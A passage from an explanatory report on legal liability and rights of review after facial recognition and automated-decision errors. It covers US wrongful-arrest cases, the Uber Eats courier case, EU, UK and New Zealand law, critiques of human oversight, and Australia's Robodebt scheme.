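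In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest. Under this American doctrine, a claimant can win damages from an official only by showing that the official violated a right and that earlier court decisions, usually in cases with similar facts, had already made the violation clear. The first people whom police wrongly arrest because of a new technology will have difficulty showing this, because there are no earlier cases. After the ruling, Jager still faced claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence.

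Du also let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Cities have no qualified immunity, but they have a different protection. Under federal civil rights law a city, unlike a private employer, does not automatically answer for its employees, and the claimant has to show that the city itself was at fault. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order and Report and Recommendation*, from an unrelated case against the county that includes Reno, lists what a claimant must allege:

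1. The claimant had a constitutional right and lost it.
2. The city or county had a policy.
3. The policy amounted to deliberate indifference to that right.
4. The policy was the "moving force" behind the violation.

The policy need not be written. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a failure to train employees can count as a policy if the need for training is obvious enough. Killinger accuses Reno of giving its officers no training in how to treat a facial recognition match. Biometric Update reports that the department had no policy on the technology, although officers used it regularly. By October 2026, the city's liability depended on the issue of training, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

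Reno's defence of its officer, Jager, may weaken the city's own defence. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the Peppermill to help them identify suspects. This makes Jager's trust in the match look more reasonable, but it also suggests that relying on such matches was the department's custom, which Killinger has to prove in his case against the city.

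Killinger wants the names of 168 people whom Reno police cited or transported after the casino's system identified them, so that he can look for other mistakes. The city objects that releasing the names would invade their privacy and that only 16 of the incidents came before his own arrest, as Conneller (2026), in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged*, reports. The point about dates has some force, since a city can hardly be indifferent to mistakes that have not happened yet. But 16 records are very few. If one identification in 50 were wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake among them would be

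1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%,

compared with 97% among all 168. The later records could also show whether officers went on treating a match as sufficient.

The software supplier's name is not public, and Killinger's known claims are against the casino, the officer and the city. None of them built the software, so none is well placed to explain what a 100% match meant.

In September 2026 the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, backed Killinger's lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026). As of mid-October, three years after the arrest, it was still undecided whether the city would have to pay anything.

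### An arrest on a match alone

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's security camera through face recognition software and concluded that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

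On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Kilmer, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based solely on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that Kilmer did not have qualified immunity at this stage.

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case before the parties have exchanged evidence, the judge assumes that the claimant's account is true. Meredith has stated a rule about uncorroborated matches but has not found that Kilmer broke it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and defendants can usually raise immunity again once there is evidence to consider.

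Two facts in Osorio's account weaken Detective Kilmer's defense. Florence police policy treats a match only as a lead, so Kilmer cannot easily say that he followed his department's practice, as Jager can. The same policy would make it harder to blame the city of Florence. The other fact comes second-hand from a newsletter article, *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (Uniting Now, 2026), which reports that the software matched the man at the bank both to an old booking photograph of Osorio and to somebody else's Facebook profile. If the report is right, Kilmer should have known before the arrest that at least one of the matches was false.

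Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio, which may help explain why the judge refused immunity. Arrests based on face recognition are fairly new, but courts decided long ago that an officer must not mislead the judge who issues a warrant.

### A witness chooses the face that software found

In January 2023 an armed man in Detroit took the car of a driver who had spent part of the day with a woman he had just met. Detective LaShauntia Oliver obtained petrol station footage of the woman and asked for a face recognition search. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The driver, who said he had been with the woman for hours, then picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up of six. Police had another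 lead, because the man they caught driving the stolen car had told them he knew the woman as Trinidad and was her friend on Facebook.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. Oliver realised at once that she was the wrong person, but said the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was not hers to make because there was a valid warrant. Police released Woodruff that evening, and she went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood for almost three more weeks.

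Woodruff sued and lost. A warrant that a magistrate has approved is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). To overcome that defence, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had deliberately or recklessly included a false statement in the warrant request or omitted a fact from it, and that this mattered to the decision. Woodruff's police record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had not seen a tattoo on the woman in the footage and did not mention it in the request. Judge Judith Levy wrote that the tattoo could have faded or been out of view, and that leaving it out may have been negligent but was not reckless. Oliver also had not known that Woodruff was pregnant. Woodruff argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would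 have revealed the pregnancy, but she cited no law that required Oliver to make the trip.

The main difference from Osorio's case is that Oliver had the driver's choice of photograph as well as a match. It is much less clear that this choice was independent evidence. In its brief for *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the ACLU argued that the match had tainted the investigation. A search returns the people who look most like the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up is likely to choose that person, guilty or not.

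The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that police think there is an even chance that the match is right. A witness picks the guilty person from a line-up 60% of the time, and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the probability that she is guilty rises from 50% to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

Now suppose that an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike, because software selected her, and that the witness would pick her 40% of the time. The same choice then raises the probability only to

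0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

The police have learned very little from the witness in the second case, though they may feel just as sure.

Levy discussed this argument at length and with some sympathy, but did not rule on it because Woodruff had declined to adopt it, and judges normally decide only what the parties argue. Detroit has since stopped its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

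Detective Oliver would probably have won even if Woodruff had made the argument and the judge had accepted it. Levy wrote that Oliver would likely have had qualified immunity, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. *Osorio v. Kilmer* may make that defence harder for officers in future, because Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeal circuit, and judges there may consider decisions from courts within the circuit when deciding whether the law was clear. But Meredith's rule covers matches without corroboration, and an officer with a witness can argue that the match was corroborated.

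| | Killinger (Nevada) | Osorio (Kentucky) | Woodruff (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Casino | Detective | Police investigator |
| Support for the match | Officer's own comparison of the pictures | None, according to Osorio | Witness chose her photograph |
| Warning signs before the arrest | Details on the licence | Reported match to a second man | Tattoo in her police record |
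| Result for the officer | Immune for the arrest | No immunity at this stage | Won |

The strength of the evidence does not fully explain these results. Jager had a licence that contradicted the match, which is more than Oliver had, and he still received immunity for the arrest. His comparison of the pictures added little because he already knew the software's result. In laboratory studies, people who know the result accept a weaker resemblance.

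### The same mistake without software

If a casino guard had picked Killinger out from memory, most of the law would have been the same. The casino would answer for the mistake as the guard's employer, Jager could still claim immunity, and Killinger would still have to prove that a city policy or custom had caused the arrest.

Police may have to treat a software match differently from an eyewitness identification. American courts generally let officers arrest someone whom an eyewitness has identified, unless there is an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Under Meredith's ruling, a software match alone is not enough for an arrest. There are reasons for this difference, even though software is much more accurate than a typical person at comparing good photographs. An eyewitness has seen the crime, and an officer can ask how good a view they had, whereas software only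 connects two pictures. Software can also find a lookalike when the culprit is not in the database. Levy noted that this may have happened in Detroit if the police searched only Michigan arrest photographs.

The argument for a higher standard is weaker when a casino is identifying banned customers, because a guard who relies on memory is also just comparing faces, and may do it worse than the software. An officer should ask for identification and take it seriously whether the match comes from a guard or from software.

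When software makes a mistake, the person harmed may try to sue its supplier, a defendant that doesn't exist when a guard makes the mistake. Nijeer Parks, whom police in New Jersey accused of shoplifting in 2019, sued the supplier Idemia as well as the agencies involved in his arrest, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest*. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names the city of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the sheriff of Jacksonville, but not the supplier of the software that flagged him as a suspect in a crime in Florida.

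Claimants have practical reasons to do as Dillon did. Constitutional claims can mostly be brought against public officials and cities, so a claim against a supplier needs another basis, such as negligence. The supplier can reply that it sells leads and that the police or the shop chose to act on one. A deployer that has paid a victim can sometimes recover the money from its supplier under their contract, which the victim rarely sees.

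### Pa Edrissa Manjang's Uber Eats account

Workers can lose income when an app fails to recognise their faces. Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Britain in 2019. The app asked couriers for selfies, which Microsoft software compared with a stored photograph. In 2021 Manjang lost access to his account, and Uber told him there had been continued mismatches between his pictures.

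Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal. His claims included indirect race discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and a drivers' union helped fund the case. Uber tried but failed to have the claim thrown out, and in March 2024, before a full hearing, it settled for an undisclosed sum. By then Manjang had his account back and was working for Uber Eats again.

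The two sides still disagree about what happened. The Commission said Manjang had no clear and effective way to challenge the technology. Uber said its checks include "robust human review" and that automated face verification was not why he temporarily lost access.

A tribunal could have decided which version of events was right. It could also have required evidence on whether the software failed Black couriers more often than white couriers. Individual couriers cannot collect that evidence because they know only about their own accounts. The settlement also left open whether Uber's human review was good enough and how far a company must answer for bias in software it buys. Another courier in the same position would have no ruling to cite.

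Manjang had good reason to settle, since he had waited years and a hearing could have left him with nothing. But some settlements do more for other people. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over stolen watches in 2020, settled with the city in 2024 for $300,000 and public, enforceable limits on how its officers use face recognition. Regulators can also impose terms on an organization that uses an automated system before a victim sues, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

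### Suing the supplier in Europe

The European Union has made software suppliers easier to sue, but only for some kinds of harm. On 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so many systems already in shops will stay under the old rules. Member states must write it into their own law. Britain has left the EU, so the directive gives no new claim to the British shoppers whom Facewatch's customers turned away.

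The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for certain harms even if it wasn't careless, and the injured person doesn't have to have bought the product. A shopper in Paris could therefore sue the company that developed a face recognition system, even though only the shop had a contract with it. If the developer is outside the EU, the shopper can sue the importer.

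The shopper would have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One false match is weak evidence of a defect, because every system produces some false matches. A far higher error rate for one group would be stronger evidence, as would a recommended threshold that was too low for use in shops.

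Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A guard's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the shop.

The main obstacle is that the directive covers only certain types of harm, namely death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its preamble, financial loss alone, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

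| What happens after a false match or non-match | Can the supplier be liable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A guard breaks the customer's wrist | Yes |
| The customer develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes |
| The customer loses earnings because of the injury | Yes |
| Staff embarrass the customer and send them away | No |
| Police hold the customer for hours without injury | No |
| A courier loses earnings because an app locks them out | No |

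(In the first three rows, the customer still has to prove a defect and its connection to the injury.)

If Killinger had been arrested in a European casino under these rules, he could have claimed for his shoulder injury but not for the 11 hours in custody itself. Manjang would have had no claim, because the rules don't cover the lost work and discrimination he complained of. A shopper who suffered only what Warren Rajah did, when Sainsbury's employees took his groceries and told him to leave, would have had no claim either.

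The directive is also little use against the organisation that made the decision. A shop that uses face recognition is not its manufacturer, and if a guard approaches the wrong customer after a correct alert, the software may not be defective. People in that position have to rely on national law, or on EU data protection law, which allows compensation for distress if the shop handled their data unlawfully. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

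## Legal rights to an explanation, a human review and a challenge

A customer wrongly ejected from a shop may care less about damages than about learning why it happened and being allowed back in. Several laws now give people a right to an explanation or a human review, but the strongest of them apply only when software decided more or less alone. That condition matters a great deal in a hypothetical case where a supermarket's system falsely matches a customer to a banned shoplifter, an employee glances at the two pictures and confirms the match, and a guard tells the customer to leave.

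### Article 22 and the guard

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

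The rules are stricter for biometric data that identifies people, and a fully automated decision based on it needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European shop whose door locked automatically when it recognised a banned customer would struggle to meet either condition, since few banned customers would consent. If the shop puts a guard between the software and the customer, the decision is no longer fully automated, so these conditions no longer apply, but the customer also loses the rights in Article 22.

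European regulators do not count a token gesture as human involvement, and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In the invented case, the guard could have dismissed the alert, which gives the supermarket a good argument that a human was meaningfully involved. To rebut it, the customer might need to show that staff almost always agree with the software, but only the supermarket has the records that would show this.

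The customer also has to show that the effect was significant. One embarrassing trip to the shop may not be enough, but a ban from most of the food shops in a region probably would be.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, an agency that estimates how likely people are to repay, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

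The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

A shop and its face recognition supplier can leave a customer in the same gap, as Warren Rajah found when Sainsbury's staff sent him to Facewatch. It is uncertain whether the reasoning in *SCHUFA* extends to face recognition alerts, because a credit score predicts what someone will do, whereas an alert only links two pictures. If it does, a shop in the EU could not avoid Article 22 merely by having a guard tell the customer the result.

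Much would depend on how often staff reject alerts. Staff in the Foodstuffs North Island trial left 31% of alerts unconfirmed, which suggests that they were not simply obeying the software. A shop whose staff confirmed 99% of alerts would look more like the German lender. But staff who checked every picture carefully would also confirm 99% of alerts if the software were very accurate, so a court would need to know what staff did with the incorrect alerts.

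### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but opinion shifted towards the view that it did, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the Court in *SCHUFA*, thought the information should cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

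The Court settled the main question in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

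The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people the extent to which different data about them would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation would be nearly useless after a false match, because the customer would learn only that the shop would have admitted them if their face had been different.

Another part of the ruling could help the customer more. A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or another person's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. In the invented case, the watchlist picture shows somebody else, and a judge could compare it with the customer's face even if the customer never saw it. However, the customer would first have to show that Article 22 covers the decision despite the guard's involvement, because the right to this information applies mainly to decisions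 under that article.

### The AI Act's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires human checks for some face recognition systems. It also gives people a right to an explanation even when a person made the final decision.

The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those for remote biometric identification. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The supermarket in the invented case would break this rule because only one employee checked the match.

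A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations and lets the system's operator be one of them. An analyst at a company like Facewatch and a shop employee could therefore be the two people. The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who already knows the first one's answer tends to favour it.

The rule does not cover police, migration, border or asylum systems if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A person misidentified by the police may therefore have less protection than one misidentified by a supermarket, even though the police can arrest them.

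The rule may not cover many shop doors either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions for a remote identification system:

1. Its purpose is to identify people.
2. It does so without their active involvement, typically at a distance.
3. It compares their biometric data with a reference database.

A watchlist system plainly meets the first and third conditions, but it may not meet the second. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, treats a stadium-entrance camera that checks for banned fans as outside the rule, on the grounds that fans actively take part by stepping in front of the system to get in.

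A supermarket could argue that its customers do the same when they walk through the door, but that argument is too broad, because it would exempt almost any camera at an entrance. Fans at a turnstile may also have to present themselves to the system, whereas shoppers walk past a ceiling camera they may not have noticed. The Commission does count cameras in a stadium's walls or ceilings if the operator uses them to identify offenders after an incident. Under that approach, the invented customer might have more protection if the supermarket searched for their face after they had left than as they came in.

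Suppliers may also be able to avoid the rules because the Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The supplier judges for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a supplier that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or reliability.

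The two-person rule does not cover verification systems, so it would not have helped Pa Edrissa Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, even in the EU.

### An explanation when a person decided

The right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, so it still applies when a guard is involved. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the affected person's right to a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it mainly fills the gap the GDPR leaves when a human takes part in the decision.

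The supermarket might comply by writing that its system had reported a match, an employee had confirmed it, and store policy was to ask banned customers to leave. This would all be true, but it would not show that the match was wrong. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. On that reading, the customer should at least learn the date of the alleged offence and how the employee checked the match, although Article 86 does not expressly require either.

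### Dates after the 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of the two-person rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management.

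Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended timetable, does not list the right to an explanation among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

If a system is on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to the companies that supply and use it only after a significant change to its design. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A supermarket could install a model in 2029 that went on the market in 2026 and not owe its customers a two-person check or an explanation under the Act, provided that the supplier had not significantly changed the design. Replacing the neural network might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply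 by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change is not retroactive, so the old article still governs B&M's treatment of Byron Long in April 2025, and the new ones apply to Sainsbury's treatment of Matt Arnold in August 2026.

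Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. If the decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

The relaxation barely helps shops that use face recognition, because the Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. A solely automated decision based on such data requires explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus either a contract or a legal basis. The Act also introduced a simpler justification for using personal data for purposes such as preventing crime, but shops that rely on it may not make significant decisions by software alone. British shops therefore have as strong a reason as European ones to keep a guard involved in these decisions.

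Facewatch already argues that it has meaningful human involvement, a phrase the Act does not define. For the intelligence services, the rules on automation do not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity" for someone to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament presumably wanted more than that from everyone else, so giving shop staff a "no match" button should not be enough if they rarely think before confirming a match. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, and the Information Commissioner's Office began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

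A less prominent change, new rules on data protection complaints, may be more useful to the customer. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* gives their start date as 19 June 2026. Organisations must make it easy to complain to them, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and report the outcome. The customer can complain about how the shop or its supplier used their data without having to prove that software made the decision.

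### New Zealand's code

New Zealand has no equivalent of Article 22. Its Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in force since November 2025, regulates the use of biometric data whether a person or an automated system makes the final decision. Organisations that were already using such data had until August 2026 to comply. If the hypothetical supermarket were in Auckland, the code would still apply even though an employee glanced at the pictures.

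Rule 8 requires reasonable steps to make sure biometric information is accurate. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's example, a store compares the accuracy of several systems before choosing one, and lists people only if it has a good enough picture of them. A supermarket that had enrolled the shoplifter from a blurred still would have trouble defending itself, even if its software was excellent.

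Rule 7 lets people ask for a correction. When someone asks for one after being misidentified, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner treats the request as a prompt to check the whole system, so one customer's complaint can protect others with similar faces. The Office also gives the example of a worker who repeatedly can't get through a door because the company enrolled a poor photograph. The company deletes the worker's old data and makes a new template from a better picture.

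These rights cover personal information but not the ejection itself, so a supermarket could correct its records and still refuse to serve the customer. Someone in Byron Long's position might also be refused a correction, because the shop may sincerely believe the accusation it recorded. In that case, New Zealand's Privacy Act lets the person attach a statement of the correction they wanted, which would at least show the next employee that the accusation was disputed.

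### When a guard decides alone

If the same guard had mistaken the customer for a shoplifter from memory, most of these rights would disappear.

| What the customer can demand | Door locks automatically | Guard acts on an alert | Guard acts from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review and a right to contest, EU | Yes, if the effect is significant | Only if the human check is a token gesture or *SCHUFA* applies | No |
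| Human review and a right to contest, UK | Yes, if the effect is significant | Only without meaningful human involvement | No |
| Explanation of the decision, EU | Yes, under the GDPR | Perhaps, under the AI Act from December 2027 | No |
| Copy of their data, EU and UK | Yes | Yes | Only if the shop keeps a record |
| Correction of their data, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Only if the shop keeps a record |

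A private shop can generally turn people away without giving a reason, as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. The law on automated decisions therefore gives the customer more rights than they would have against the guard alone, but the middle column shows how many of those rights become uncertain when software and a guard act together.

Public agencies often have to give reasons and allow appeals, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. A right to human review adds little for someone who can already go to a tribunal, as disability claimants in Britain can. It matters most where there was no procedure before, as in shops.

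### Green's case against relying on human review

Most of these laws assume that a person who checks the software will catch its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) tested that assumption against 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Others demand more of the reviewer. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use face recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

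According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. Green concludes that the policies do harm, because they let governments adopt faulty software by relying on a safeguard that does not work. The supplier and the agency can then pass the blame to the employee who failed to catch the error.

The shop door is a good example of the second step. Once a guard is added, Article 22 no longer applies to the shop, whether or not the guard ever corrects a mistake, and the companies can call it human error when something goes wrong.

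Green would allow both algorithms and human review but require agencies to justify them beforehand. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed reviewers can do their job and that the software improves on what people decide without it. It would then publish the explanation and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Adding a reviewer would not justify using an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy.

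### Replies

Green's evidence concerns people who check the software's output as it appears. Reviews under Article 22 and its British replacement come later, when the affected person can bring a receipt or a passport. An employee's failure to spot a false match unaided is weak evidence that they would ignore a passport, although staff did in Te Ani Solomon's case. In Michigan, staff working with the software made thousands of bad fraud findings, but judges upheld few of those they heard on appeal. Green's argument is therefore stronger against routine checks than against appeals.

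It is also possible to make routine checks better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, accepts much of Green's diagnosis. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, whatever their experience. The EDPS concludes that a reviewer is useful only under certain conditions, which a shop could apply as follows:

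- Reviewers have enough time to step in. An employee should not have to decide while the customer is walking away.
- They have real authority to overrule the software and do not fear the consequences. A shop should not punish an employee who dismisses an alert that turns out to be right.
- The system shows how confident it is and gives a clear rationale for its result.
- The screen encourages critical thinking, for example by asking the employee to note a difference between the faces before confirming a match.
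- The system hands over or stops when conditions are unsuitable, such as when the picture is too dark.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation would design its safeguards as if the system were acting alone. A supermarket that followed this advice would offer the ejected customer a proper review without first arguing about how carefully an employee had looked at the pictures. The EDPS stresses that it is not interpreting the law, so the customer could not use the advice to demand a review.

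These conditions make good review more likely but cannot show that it has happened. The AI Act's general rules on oversight have the same weakness. They require suppliers to enable reviewers to stay aware that they may over-rely on the software. A short training video might achieve this without helping anyone catch more mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only the experiments would address Green's objection.

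Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose that a shop shows its staff pairs of pictures it knows to be mismatches, and that they catch a share p of the n pairs. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If staff catch 90% of 20 test pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. With 100 pairs, which a chain could easily assemble, it falls to about 6 points. The supermarkets in the New Zealand trial could not measure the catch rate from their ordinary work, because each received only about 120 alerts a year and most of those were probably correct.

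Another objection is that Green's procedure could keep a bad human practice in place while officials gather evidence about its replacement. If staff working from memory stop more innocent people than the software would, the delay also harms people. Green's requirement that the software improve on human decisions partly answers this objection, because an agency must measure how well people decide on their own to show an improvement. Few agencies or shops have measured this.

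The proposal covers governments, so it would not apply to a supermarket. New Zealand's trial is the nearest private equivalent because the Privacy Commissioner examined the results before Foodstuffs North Island made its system permanent. The Commissioner accepted the trial even though nobody had measured how often staff missed a false match. Requiring evidence beforehand protects customers only if the reviewer is willing to refuse when the most important figure is missing.

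## What it has cost to withdraw a system and repair its decisions

Advance checks will miss some faulty systems, which organisations then have to correct in use. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Mullainathan argued that this is easier with software than with people. The column contrasts two studies that Mullainathan co-wrote. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that a white-sounding name brought 50% more calls for interview than a black-sounding one. The other tested an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm measured sickness by past spending, and because less money is spent on black patients than on equally sick white ones, it understated what black patients needed.

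The hiring managers' bias is hard to correct because the study could not show which firms were at fault, and training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The algorithm had one identifiable fault, and both the researchers and the manufacturer built versions that would fix it. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help.

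Critics of automated systems reply that changing the software is the easy part. An organisation comes to depend on a system, dismisses the staff who used to do the work, and defends the decisions it has already made. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Mullainathan is writing about future decisions. A corrected algorithm does nothing for a patient who missed out on care last year. The whole cost of undoing a system or a human practice has four parts:

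- stopping it
- finding the people it affected
- repairing their decisions
- replacing the capacity that the organisation has lost.

An update can make stopping cheap and leave the rest as expensive as before. The number of past errors that need repair is roughly

decisions a year × share that are wrong × years before it stops.

Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong, while a program makes 100,000 and gets 2% wrong. After three years, the clerk has made 150 errors and the program 6,000. A hundred such clerks would have made 15,000, so the program is more accurate. But an agency that could never have afforded a hundred clerks now has 6,000 cases to reopen.

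### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-documented example of such a backlog. The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Australian law bases welfare payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. The scheme divided that total evenly among the fortnights, much as Michigan's software did with quarterly wages.

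The following example is invented, with simplified benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, which comes to A$26,000. She then gives up work to study and correctly reports that she earns nothing. For the next 13 fortnights she receives a student benefit, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400. Averaging gives her an income of

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

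for the whole year, including the months in which she had no job. The scheme concludes that it overpaid her by

0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$300 a fortnight,

or A$3,900 over the 13 fortnights. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she owes A$4,290. Her true debt is zero.

Deanna Amato's case was very similar. She had worked full-time for six months and then studied. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) reports that Centrelink, the department's welfare payments service, sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, and that she first heard of her A$2,754 debt when Centrelink took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, officials recalculated the debt and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

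Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. An analysis for the later public inquiry, which its author summarised on the website Austaxpolicy, found that among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to at most 10% on parenting payments.

Staff had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but only as a last resort. Each year they examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious-looking files, and they could ask employers for details. The plan for the new scheme was to conduct 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old rate. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The department deliberately left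 its compliance team's telephone number off the letters. It also expected people to document earnings from up to five years before, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and many of the remaining cases were then decided by averaging.

### Five years from the first warning to the halt

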